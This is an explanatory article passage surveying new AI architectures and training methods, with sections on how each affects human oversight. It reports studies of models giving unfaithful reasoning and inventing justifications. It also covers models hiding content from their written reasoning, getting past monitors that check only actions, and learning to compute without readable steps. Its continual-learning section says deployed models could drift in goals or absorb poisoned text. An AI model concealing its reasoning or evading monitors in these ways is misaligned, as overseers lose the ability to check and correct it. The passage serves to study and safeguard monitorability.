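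| Model with a billion parameters | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, loss on all tokens | 40.6 | 48.4 | 35.4 |
| With loss on responses only | 47.7 | 69.8 | 47.0 |
| With two-way attention on instructions | 53.2 | 75.1 | 48.4 |
| With HRM's loops | 60.7 | 84.5 | 56.2 |

The loops add 7.6 points on MMLU and 9.5 on GSM8K, but these gains depend on the order in which the changes are added. Added first, to the plain transformer, the loops would contribute 3.1 and 17.8 points. A transformer with 3 billion parameters, trained on the same data with the same amount of computation, scored 56.7 on MMLU, which cuts the looped model's advantage there to 4 points. It scored 75.7 on GSM8K, so the advantage in mathematics mostly remains. HRM's particular arrangement may be important, because simpler looped transformers did not consistently beat larger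 ordinary ones.

The first row of the table is a plain transformer, with no loops and the usual loss. It outscores Google's Gemma 3 4B on both mathematics tests, where Gemma gets 38.4 and 24.2, with about a hundredth of the computation. Gemma is well ahead on MMLU, as expected, because it was trained on far more text. The claimed 96- to 432-fold reduction in computation therefore reflects a specialised dataset and training method as well as the architecture.

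HRM-Text is also far from the frontier. Qwen3-4B scores 96.4 per cent on a subset of the MATH problems by reasoning at length in writing. According to The Indian Express, Sapient's chief executive said HRM-Text is not yet a plug-and-play replacement for ChatGPT. Nobody has published a test of whether its gain from looping holds at frontier scale.

### What monitors would lose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Written reasoning is useful evidence because it can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it.

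The architecture gives some reason to trust this evidence. In an ordinary transformer, a chain of steps longer than the number of layers has to pass through the text, where a monitor can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 position paper by 41 researchers from AI companies and research institutes, argued for protecting this readability. As Galetti (2026) summarises the argument in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, readable reasoning was a lucky by-product of how developers made models reason, so a different architecture could remove it. The researchers asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

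Looping weakens the guarantee by allowing more steps between one written token and the next. The difference is partly one of degree, since ordinary transformers also compute in their layers without writing text, and a developer can cap the number of loops. Starting each token's loop from the previous token's final state, as Geiping and colleagues tried with Huginn, is a larger change. Information then returns from the end of the network to the beginning without appearing in the text, and the hidden chain of computation can continue through the whole answer.

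Critics reply that written reasoning is already unreliable. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Models rewarded for following misleading hints often invented other justifications for their answers. Zaman and Srivastava replied in 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed Anthropic's test passed other measures of faithfulness.

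The hint experiments also test a case where concealment is fairly easy, because a model can use a hint without any long calculation, so they are weaker evidence about plans that take many steps. Even so, reading the reasoning does not always help. In one simulation, a monitoring model missed 19 per cent of violations when it saw only the agent's actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. In other experiments that Exame cites, however, the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not.

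Models are also getting better at controlling their written reasoning. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that in an OpenAI-led study of 13 earlier models, none altered its reasoning as instructed more than about 15 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra did so in 60.9 per cent of cases for reasoning of around 1,000 tokens, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Neither figure shows how often models hide anything unprompted.

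AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Recent models can do harder tasks without writing anything down, leave specified content out of their reasoning more reliably, and more often get past monitors that check only their actions. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful.

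These results strengthen both sides of the argument. Written reasoning is a less complete record of a model's reasoning than it used to be, so overseers would lose less if an architecture removed it. But they have few good substitutes. Researchers can decode some internal states, and the original HRM's intermediate grids show it trying and abandoning paths through a maze. In TRM, however, the current answer y decodes into a readable grid, but the working state z, which guides the next answer, does not.

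No frontier model is publicly confirmed to use latent reasoning of this kind. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, whose designs are public, run each layer once per pass. Galetti writes that OpenAI's Astra models loop an interim result through the transformer several times before each token, but the source is an opinion column, not a technical disclosure. Looping could explain Astra's ability to solve long problems without writing out its reasoning, but so could a larger or better-trained ordinary transformer. AISI's test is useful either way because it measures how much a model can do without written reasoning.

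## Training a model to predict something other than the next word

A looped model still learns by predicting text. HRM-Text counted the loss only on responses, but it kept the rule that almost every language model follows:

p(x) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The probability p(x) of a text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Training minimises −log p(x), the sum of the losses at every position. Every probability distribution over texts can be written as such a product, so the formula doesn't exclude any of them.

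When a next-word model generates text, it works from left to right and cannot change a token after producing it. Each token also needs its own pass through the network, and when a chip serves one user, it spends most of that pass fetching parameters and cached text from memory. Speculative decoding helps, but *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) says the best current methods produce only 3 to 6 tokens per pass. However, a next-word model gives an exact probability for any text, so researchers can easily compare two models on the same document.

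### Text diffusion

Text diffusion trains a model to repair damaged text. In masked diffusion, the most common form, each training example gets a random number t between 0 and 1, and the software hides each token with probability t. The network sees the remaining tokens, on both sides of every gap, and predicts the hidden ones. The loss is

L = E[(1/t) · Σ −log p(xᵢ | visible tokens)]

The sum covers the hidden tokens, and E is the average over random choices of t and of what to hide. With t = 0.5, the software might hide "capital", "is" and "Paris" in "The capital of France is Paris". The loss adds up the three errors and doubles the total to make up for the visible half of the text. L is an upper bound on the model's exact error, −log p(x).

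To generate text, the model starts with every token hidden, predicts them all, fills in its most confident predictions and repeats. Filling in one token per step saves no time. Filling in several is faster but causes errors, because the model chooses each one independently of the others in that step. Suppose the next two words should be "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. If the model chooses both words at once, half the time it produces "New Angeles" or "Los York", which it would never do if it chose one word before predicting the other.

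### DiffusionGemma's speed and quality

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, an open model from June 2026, generates text in blocks of 256 tokens. Each block starts as random tokens, and each step produces a probability distribution for every position. The sampler ranks positions by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token has all the probability. Starting with the most certain position, it keeps tokens until their total entropy passes 0.1, and it replaces the rest with new random tokens. Sampling stops when the average entropy is below 0.005 and two steps in a row give the same text, or after 48 steps. The finished block is added to the key-value cache before the next one begins.

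Because DiffusionGemma was trained on text with some tokens replaced at random rather than left blank, it can change any token in the current block, including one it kept earlier. In one test, researchers asked it how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer to come before the reasoning. It drafted 9, filled in the reasoning, and changed the answer to 8.

Google made the model by converting Gemma 4 26B, an ordinary next-token model, using less than a tenth of the original's training tokens. After fine-tuning alone, it produced about 5 tokens per pass and often repeated itself when limited to 48 steps. A second training stage rewarded good answers and trained the model to produce in a few steps the text it had previously written in many steps. Output rose to almost 20 tokens per pass, and a block now takes about 12 steps on average.

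| Model | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (code) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, with speculative decoding | 88.3 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 303 |
| DiffusionGemma, writing one token at a time | 84.2 | 79.8 | 71.4 | 204 |
| DiffusionGemma, writing by diffusion | 69.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 1,479 |
| Mercury 2, diffusion (Inception Labs) | 91.7 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 600 |
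| LLaDA 2.1 Flash, diffusion | 80.0 | 68.7 | 39.4 | 375 |

The second and third rows use the same parameters, so comparing them separates the effect of the conversion from the effect of writing in parallel. On AIME, the conversion lowered the score by about 4 points and parallel writing lowered it by another 15. On code, the conversion caused more of the loss. Some of the loss may come from shorter reasoning, since DiffusionGemma's answers averaged 4,001 tokens and Gemma 4's averaged 7,207. Mercury 2, a closed model of unknown size, shows that diffusion can reach high scores. Its speed figure comes from a public service running on unknown hardware, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

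DiffusionGemma's speed advantage also depends on how busy the chip is. With a single user, its pass over 256 tokens uses arithmetic circuits that an ordinary model would leave idle. At around 32 simultaneous requests, an ordinary model uses those circuits too and starts to produce more text in total than DiffusionGemma. The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5* reports that Google recommends DiffusionGemma where fast responses matter, but not where quality is critical.

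### The cost of pretraining with diffusion

Converting a finished model avoids most of the computation needed for pretraining. An often-quoted 2025 study by Nie and colleagues found that training a masked diffusion model from scratch takes about 16 times as much computation as next-token training to reach the same loss. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to check whether this figure holds with current methods.

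| Design | Computation relative to next-token training |
|---|---|
| Masked diffusion over the whole text, scored by the bound L | 17.8× |
| The same models, scored by exact probability | 12.8× |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6× |
| Blocks of 32, separate encoder and decoder | 7.8× |
| Blocks of 8, separate encoder and decoder | 4.6× |
| Blocks of 4, separate encoder and decoder | 3.0× |

The first improvement changes only how the model is measured. L averages over random orders of filling in the text, but in practice samplers start with the most certain positions. Scoring each text in the order the sampler would choose gives a better probability, and an exact one. The encoder-decoder version saves computation by using some layers to process the finished text and others to repair the current block, instead of sending both through the whole network.

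Smaller blocks need less pretraining compute largely because they bring the model closer to next-token prediction. A block of 4 can yield at most 4 tokens per pass, which speculative decoding already achieves without a new objective. Getting a larger speed-up from blocks of 32 would take 7.8 times as much pretraining compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 0.13.

The gap looks like a roughly constant factor, because the fitted exponents are similar, at 0.0618 for next-token models and 0.0624 for the encoder-decoder with blocks of 32. In a test at 3 × 10²⁰ operations, the gap was close to the predicted size. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about 10²⁵ operations by the usual estimate, so applying the curves at that scale means extrapolating a long way.

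Diffusion may do better than next-token training when text is scarce. Wang and colleagues cite two studies in which masked diffusion eventually overtook next-token training on data that both models saw many times. This is probably because each repetition hides different tokens, which gives the model a new exercise. Loss may also be a poor way to compare different kinds of model. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1.7 billion parameters. Diffusion with random replacements, the kind DiffusionGemma uses, beat both next-token and masked models on school mathematics despite a worse loss. In Wang and colleagues' own tests on eight other benchmarks, however, lower loss mostly went with higher accuracy.

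The largest gap between diffusion and next-token models may now be in later training. The Decoder reports that iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens, averaged 63.9 on standard benchmarks, against 63.3 for the next-token model Qwen2.5 7B. After fine-tuning, iLLaDA scored 67.1 and Qwen2.5 scored 77.1. iLLaDA's developers attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which only Qwen2.5 had.

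### Reading a diffusion model's drafts

After each step, DiffusionGemma passes the current draft, which people can read, and a vector for each position to the next step. Each vector is an average of token embeddings weighted by the model's predictions, so it can carry several alternatives at once.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates the longest chain of computation that the model can perform without passing through something readable. This chain is up to 28.6 times as long as in Gemma 4 if people cannot read the model's vectors, and 1.1 times as long if they can. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which built the model.

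Engels and colleagues tested which figure applies by removing every token with a probability below 3 per cent from the vectors. Benchmark scores stayed about the same, so the removed tokens seem unnecessary. Even at the first step, more than 85 per cent of the remaining tokens matched the final text at or near that position, or were close to it in meaning. The lower figure is therefore closer to correct for this model, but they warn that a different design or heavy reinforcement learning could make the vectors harder to read.

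Some reasoning appears only in the drafts. In one task, the model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers and then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor that saw only the finished text would miss that step. On standard tests, however, monitors reading the finished text did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4, perhaps because long answers span many blocks and the model cannot revise earlier blocks. An overseer who wants the full record has to save about 12 drafts of every block.

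### LeCun's case against next-token models

Diffusion changes the order in which a model predicts tokens. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, wants systems that predict something else altogether. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate in left-to-right text. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

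(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001 and n = 7,200, the formula gives 0.07 per cent. Gemma 4's answers averaged about 7,200 tokens on seven benchmarks, where it scored between 77 and 99 per cent. The error rate could be lower than one in a thousand, but the formula also implies that longer answers should be less accurate. As DeepSeek-V4-Pro's competition scores showed, reasoning at length can instead make a model far more accurate. The formula wrongly assumes that models never recover from a mistake, when they can notice one and correct it in later tokens.

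LeCun also argues that text contains too little about the physical world, so machines should learn from video and plan their actions with a model that predicts what will happen next. High scores in mathematics aren't evidence against this argument. *VJEPA* (2026) describes his 2022 proposal for a hierarchy of such models, some predicting fine movements over short periods and others broad outcomes over longer ones.

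### Predicting representations

Many pixels in the next frame of a video are both unpredictable and unimportant. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) gives changing light and shifting backgrounds as examples. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a summary of the next observation instead of each pixel. One encoder turns the current observation into an embedding, which is a vector that represents it. A second encoder does the same for the next observation, and a predictor estimates the second embedding from the first.

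For a robot, the predictor also receives the action. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives the loss for a version in which both encoders are the same network E:

L = ‖P(E(oₖ), g(aₖ)) − E(oₖ₊₁)‖² + λR(E)

Here oₖ is the observation at step k, g(aₖ) is the encoded action and P is the predictor. The squared distance is the prediction error. LeCun calls such systems energy-based because the error acts as an energy, which is lower the better a predicted future fits. Unlike a next-token model, a JEPA does not have to turn this energy into a probability.

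Without the last term, the error would be zero if E gave the same vector for every observation and P always predicted that vector, but the embedding would contain no information. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) calls this representation collapse. R(E) prevents it by penalising embeddings that vary too little. One version requires each number in the embedding to vary across examples and discourages different numbers from carrying the same information. Another, SIGReg, pushes the embeddings towards a bell-shaped distribution that spreads equally in all directions.

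*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes a way to discourage collapse without adding a term to the loss. The second encoder is a slowly moving average of the first, and gradients do not pass through it. Training therefore cannot reduce the error by directly pulling the two embeddings together, though collapse remains mathematically possible.

### Planning with a JEPA

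To plan, the system encodes the current camera image and an image of the goal. It proposes many sequences of actions and applies the predictor repeatedly to find where each would lead:

êₖ₊ᵢ = P(êₖ₊ᵢ₋₁, g(aₖ₊ᵢ₋₁))

The planner scores each action sequence by the distance between the predicted embedding and the goal's embedding. A common search method keeps the best sequences, samples new ones similar to them and repeats. The robot then performs the first action of the best sequence, takes a new image and plans again.

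The best-known demonstration is Meta's V-JEPA 2. According to *RoboJEPA* (2026), Meta trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and then trained a predictor on a small amount of robot data. The system could then move objects with a robot arm towards goals shown in images, without training on those tasks. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable method that generated pixels needed about 4 minutes.

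Sixteen seconds per action is still slow for most practical work, and *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* calls the performance of earlier JEPA planners promising but limited. The results show that planning is much faster when the model doesn't predict pixels, but they are weaker evidence that JEPA will replace next-token models, even in robotics. Some developers combine the approaches. *Vision-Predictor-Action* describes a system that feeds JEPA's video features into an existing model, which turns images and instructions into robot actions.

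The main benefit for an overseer is that the cost function is explicit. Engineers can read the formula that ranks the plans, change the goal, or add a penalty for entering a forbidden area. They can also log every plan the search considered. A language model's goals, by contrast, are spread through its parameters.

The predicted states are harder to inspect, because a JEPA has no decoder to turn an embedding back into an image. Researchers can train one separately, but it may miss or invent details. The cost function also depends on what the encoder represents. If the encoder has learned to ignore a glass on the table, a plan that knocks it over gets no penalty. Search makes this worse because it favours plans whose predicted outcomes are mistakenly scored as good. *VJEPA* predicts a range of possible next states instead of one, which could let a planner avoid uncertain outcomes, but according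 to *From Generation to Simulation*, this is supported only by theory and toy experiments so far.

### Two systems that do not write

TypeSafe AI's Jev, launched in September 2026, reads text but returns only decisions. It can give the probability that a statement is true, choose from a list of options or place something on a scale (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). It answers all the questions about a document in parallel.

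*Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. Jev cannot invent text, which is the only sense in which Almeida, TypeSafe's founder, is right that it "can't hallucinate". It can still misclassify information or be manipulated by an attack, as Tom's Hardware notes in *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*. TypeSafe lists counting and multi-step questions among Jev's weaknesses.

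Jev's usefulness for oversight depends on calibration: answers given a 90 per cent probability should be right 90 per cent of the time. Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence* reports an outside test on 1,105 cases from a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in what an agent reads. Jev's answers with a stated probability of at least 90 per cent were all correct, but they covered only 41.1 per cent of cases. Software could act on those answers and send the other cases to a person. The test did not compare Jev with an ordinary classifier, so it does not show that Jev's design was responsible for the result.

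Developers can fully limit what Jev outputs, because it can return only the options they supply. They learn much less about why it chose one. Jev gives a number and no reasoning, so an overseer can judge it only by its track record.

Accelerated Understanding, founded by Anima Anandkumar and Benedikt Jenik, has a model that predicts physical quantities instead of words. The model uses neural operators, which learn to turn one function into another. For example, the input might be the temperature at every point of a chip, and the output might be the temperature at every point a second later. Because the network learns a relation between functions rather than between fixed lists of numbers, the same parameters can work on coarse and fine grids.

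Business Standard's *AI founders who walked away from Bezos' Prometheus to model the universe* reports the company's claim that the model handled 5 trillion pieces of data in one prompt, about 5 million times as many as leading language models usually accept. The comparison is loose, since one measurement in a simulation carries much less meaning than a word, and the figure does not indicate accuracy. Better evidence for the underlying method comes from 凤凰网科技's *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026), which reports that Anandkumar's team had earlier matched the accuracy of conventional weather forecasts.

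A neural operator's predictions are easier to check than a transformer's, although its internal vectors are no easier to interpret. Engineers can compare a predicted temperature with a sensor reading, or test whether a predicted flow conserves mass, without knowing how the network produced the prediction.

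## Models that go on learning while in use

Developers usually train a model, freeze its parameters, test it and release it. They may fine-tune a new version on users' feedback, but the released model does not learn from its users (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, January 2026). If a user corrects a chatbot, the correction affects the rest of that conversation, because it is part of the text the model reads, but not the next conversation.

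### Notes and long contexts as substitutes

Developers can work around a model's fixed parameters by putting the necessary information into its context. They can also let an agent write notes, which its software later puts back into the context when they seem relevant. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* counts both methods as continual learning if the changes persist during deployment, even though the parameters stay the same.

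*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* makes the optimistic case for relying on context. New employees may need six months to become useful, but a model that can hold six months of experience in its context might never need to change its parameters. However, *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) finds that models can take in far more text than they can reliably use. As a text grows, irrelevant tokens can draw attention weight away from relevant ones. In the paper's experiments, a few gradient updates on the input text helped existing models more than extra written reasoning did.

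### One update, step by step

Test-time training builds such updates into the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, describe a layer whose memory is itself a small model f with parameters W. For each token, the layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q, as attention does. The inner loss is the memory's error when it predicts the value from the key:

ℓ(W) = ‖f(k; W) − v‖²

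The layer takes one gradient step to reduce this error, then reads the updated memory with the query:

W′ = W − η∇ℓ(W), output = f(q; W′)

If f is a single matrix, this is the delta rule, which Kimi K3's recurrent layers already use. Sun and colleagues also tried a two-layer network, which can store more complicated relations between keys and values.

Google's Titans design adds momentum and forgetting. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, use an update of this form:

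U′ = μU − η∇ℓ(M), M′ = αM + U′

M holds the memory's parameters, and U is a running record of recent updates. μ sets how much of that record carries over, and α is the share of the old memory that the layer keeps. The layer computes η, μ and α from the current token.

Suppose the memory is a single number, 1, and a token with key 1 has the value 4. The loss is (1 − 4)² = 9 and its slope is −6, so with η = 0.1 the gradient step contributes 0.6. If U was 0.2 and μ is 0.5, momentum contributes another 0.1. With α = 0.95, the memory becomes 0.95 + 0.7 = 1.65, which is closer to 4.

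Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise", because the memory barely changes when it already predicts a value well. Momentum extends the effect of a surprising token to the tokens after it, which may be important even if they are predictable. Forgetting makes room for new information. Removing forgetting hurt text prediction more than removing any other single part they tested, raising perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 27.0 to 29.0.

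Ordinary training forms an outer loop around these updates. It determines how the layer makes keys, values and queries, how it sets the learning rate, and which parameters the memory starts with, which are the same for every text. Training these starting parameters requires backpropagating through the inner gradient steps, which means computing gradients of gradients.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, show why the outer loop is necessary. They trained a tiny model without attention in the normal way, then let it update itself during use, but the updates barely helped. When they instead used the outer loop to minimise the loss after the updates, the model did almost as well as one with full attention.

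Updating after every token is slow, because each gradient can't be computed until the previous update is finished. Sun and colleagues therefore compute the gradients for 16 tokens in parallel, all from the same parameters. Larger groups allow more parallel work but make the predictions worse.

### An architecture with an optimiser inside it

Designing a test-time training layer means choosing a model as the memory and an optimiser to train it. Sun and colleagues prove that a very simple design is equivalent to linear attention. Its memory is a matrix that starts at zero, and it computes every gradient at that starting point. The gradient for each token is then −2vkᵀ, so with a learning rate of ½, each token adds vkᵀ to the memory, which is linear attention's update.

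Computing each gradient from the latest parameters instead gives the delta rule. Shrinking the parameters slightly at each step (weight decay) adds forgetting. These architectures therefore differ in the optimiser they use.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to optimisers, since the running averages inside Adam and Muon are also a kind of memory. The paper describes a model and its training as a set of nested learning problems that update at different rates. In a transformer, for example, attention takes in every new token, while the feed-forward parameters stay fixed after training. The team used this view to design an optimiser with an extra, slower memory of gradients. It beat AdamW and Muon on small image models, but each step took longer than with Muon.

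The Hope architecture replaces each feed-forward network with a chain of several that update at different rates. A version of Titans comes before the chain. Its parts that produce the keys, values, learning rates and forgetting rates also update during use, so the model's rule for learning changes as it reads.

This has a practical cost, because the serving software then needs gradients and an optimiser too.

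### Results so far

| Design | Largest model trained from scratch | Longest text tested, in tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training layers | 1.3 billion parameters | 32,000 | Predictions keep improving to the end, like a transformer's; Mamba's stop improving after 16,000 |
| Titans | 760 million | Over 2 million | Averages 52.5 on eight language and common-sense tests; transformer 48.6 |
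| Hope | 1.3 billion | 10 million | Averages 58.0 on the same kind of tests; Titans 56.8, transformer 53.4 |
| End-to-end test-time training | 3 billion | 128,000 | Lower loss than full attention; processes a 128,000-token input 2.7 times faster |

The largest of these models has about a thousandth of Kimi K3's parameters. K3 shows that the simplest version, which uses a matrix as the memory, works in a frontier model, but it provides no evidence about larger memories.

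The designs are weak at exact recall. Tandon and colleagues hid a pass-key in texts of 128,000 tokens. Their model found it 6 per cent of the time, while a transformer with full attention found it 99 per cent. Their model has ordinary attention over only the latest 8,000 tokens, or 6.25 per cent of the text. It seems to have found the pass-key only when attention could still reach it, so the updated parameters retained almost nothing of it. When Hope had to look up one of several keys in a 16,000-token text, it scored 14.8 per cent, compared with 61.4 per cent for a transformer.

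Hope kept its accuracy on inputs of up to ten million tokens in BABILong, a test that scatters facts through a very long document. But this required fine-tuning on the task, and Behrouz and colleagues warn that small models, including Hope, can do much worse without it.

A lower loss doesn't prove better memory either. Most of the advantage Tandon and colleagues measured came from early tokens, and it was present before the model's first update. They suggest this is because the starting parameters only have to suit the next stretch of text, since later updates will adapt them to the rest. Training with the method is also 3.4 times slower than with full attention at 8,000 tokens, the length they used for pretraining, although it is 1.2 times faster at 128,000.

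Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) tested Titans independently in *Titans Revisited* and got mixed results. They had to guess some details because Google had not released its code. On a film-recommendation task, adding the memory raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, but an established model scored 0.45. They then froze the rest of a language model and updated only its memory. Accuracy hardly changed over 50 passes through the data, then slowly fell, which shows that updating a memory doesn't guarantee useful learning. They suggest that the frozen parts may not have suited the changing memory. These models were small and processed text in short chunks, so the results are weak evidence of how Titans would perform at a larger scale.

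### Catastrophic forgetting

The test-time training layers of Sun and colleagues reset to the same initial memory before each text, so they lose what they learned from the previous one. *Nested Learning* therefore classes test-time training as a form of in-context learning, whereas Lawfare treats the term as another name for continual learning.

A model that keeps what it learns may lose what it knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting when the loss is sudden and severe. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, in the newsletter Transformer, researchers first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects large language models. The same parameters support many abilities, and the gradient from a new text carries no information about what the old abilities need. An update can so improve one ability and ruin another, just as writing to a recurrent memory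 disturbs entries with overlapping keys.

IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three common defences: mixing in old examples, limiting changes to important parameters, and adding new parameters for new skills. Resetting the memory after each text prevents lasting damage, but updates could still harm pretrained knowledge until the reset. Tandon and colleagues therefore update only the feed-forward networks in the last quarter of the layers and give each of those layers a second network that stays fixed.

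If a fast network in Hope overwrites something, a slower one may still have it and can help to restore it. Behrouz and colleagues tested this by having models learn to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in the context. An ordinary model lost most of what it had gained. Hope with three extra memory levels nearly matched the ordinary model's scores when that model learned each language separately. The researchers still say that catastrophic forgetting is not solved in general, because a network with limited capacity has to discard some information to make room for more.

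Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published on 27 October 2026, adds parameters and rehearsal. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains how it works. During use, the model keeps new information in fast, temporary memory. In a scheduled sleep phase, it stops taking input and activates dormant experts. Training transfers the new information into these experts, and the software then clears the temporary memory. Finally, the model generates examples that mix subjects and trains on the most useful ones.

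When a model learned several new languages in turn this way, its performance on the earlier ones hardly fell, whereas ordinary fine-tuning caused forgetting. Google also tested the method on mathematics with an existing 8-billion-parameter model, so the evidence now extends beyond very small models. These results are not an independent check on the earlier work on Titans and Hope, because two of the same researchers, Behrouz and Mirrokni, announced them.

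### Testing a model that changes

When a safety institute tests a fixed model, its results apply until the developer releases a new version. A model that keeps learning while in use may soon differ from the one the institute tested.

Designs that reset after each text mostly avoid this problem. Their behaviour still depends only on the released parameters, the text and any random choices in sampling, so testers can reproduce it. But testers need to use long texts. The model that Tandon and colleagues built makes its first update after about 1,000 tokens and around 128 updates in a 128,000-token text, so a test with only short prompts would never reach an updated version.

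Persistent learning creates a harder problem because copies of a model diverge and could behave differently for each user. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, points out that people trust current models partly because a model that worked yesterday should work today. Giving a million users personal copies would create a million versions to test, but if they all shared one copy, a single user's input could affect everyone.

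Continued learning could change a model's goals as well as its knowledge. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes how an agent might revise its objectives while reasoning about them, or pick up goals from other copies through shared notes. Safety training is also no longer the last stage of training, so later learning can undo it. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) adds that many alignment methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, assume a single base model that stays the same.

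A model that learns while in use can also retain its mistakes. Once the model from Tandon and colleagues has written enough tokens to fill a batch, it trains on its own output, including any errors. Resetting the model after each session confines the errors to that session, but a model that keeps its updates could carry them into the next. An attacker could also plant text for the model to learn from. Titans changes its memory most for tokens that it predicts badly, so unusual text might have a disproportionate effect, although this is inferred from the update rule and not from an experiment. As with a recurrent memory, an operator cannot remove what the model has learned by deleting a single entry.

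### Correcting and limiting what a model learns

Continual learning could also make models easier to correct, because a model that kept a correction would need it only once. Today, a chatbot user may have to repeat a correction in the next session, and a permanent fix usually has to wait for a new version. The sleep framework might also make some learning reversible, because it puts new information into separate experts. An operator could try switching off the experts trained during a bad period, though this would work poorly if later learning depended on them.

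The simplest safeguard is to reset the model to its tested parameters after each session, or to a saved version when something goes wrong. This discards useful learning along with harmful learning. Developers can instead restrict updates to a few layers or keep the learning rate low. These limits help, but a small change in parameters can still change behaviour greatly.

*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* proposes making a model's character so stable that even direct fine-tuning could not easily override it. This would protect the model from malicious users, but it would also make a flawed character harder for the developer to fix.

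Repeating a full set of safety tests after every update would cost too much. Sleep phases would make testing more practical, because lasting changes happen only at planned times. Testers could examine the model after each phase, before it returned to users, and operators could restore the previous version if it failed. Before release, testers could also let copies of the model learn from ordinary and hostile users in a sandbox and see how the copies changed.

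Outside testers would need to know when to repeat their tests. Search Engine Journal warns that if Google put the sleep framework into its products, the products' knowledge would change on a schedule that nobody outside the company could see.

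## Replacing Adam as the optimiser

The optimisers inside test-time training layers run while a model reads a text. A separate optimiser trains the model's own parameters. For about a decade, most developers used Adam or its variant AdamW for this, but that changed quickly after 2025. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) reports that developers now use Muon to train the weight matrices of most of the leading open mixture-of-experts models.

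### How AdamW sets each step

For a parameter θ with gradient g, AdamW's two running averages are

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then updates the parameter:

θ ← θ − η·m/(√v + ε) − ηλθ

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. The last term is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero.

Dividing by √v scales each parameter's step separately, so the size of the step depends on how consistent the gradient is rather than how large it is. If a parameter's gradient stays at 0.001, m and √v both settle at 0.001 and the parameter moves by η. If the gradient stays at 10, the parameter also moves by η. But if the gradient keeps switching between 1 and −1, the values nearly cancel in m while √v stays at 1, so with β₁ = 0.9 the parameter moves by only about 5 per cent of η.

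AdamW treats a matrix as a list of unrelated numbers. But most of a transformer's parameters are in matrices that map one vector to another, and the effect of changing one entry depends on how the others change.

### Scaling directions instead of entries

Suppose the gradient for a small weight matrix is

G = [5.05 4.95; 4.95 5.05]

Multiplying G by the vector (1, 1) gives (10, 10), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.1, −0.1). The factors 10 and 0.1 are the singular values of G. They measure how strongly G acts along each of its main directions, so this gradient is a hundred times stronger in one direction than in the other.

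On its first step, after correcting for the fact that its averages start at zero, AdamW divides each entry by its own size. Only the signs remain:

[1 1; 1 1]

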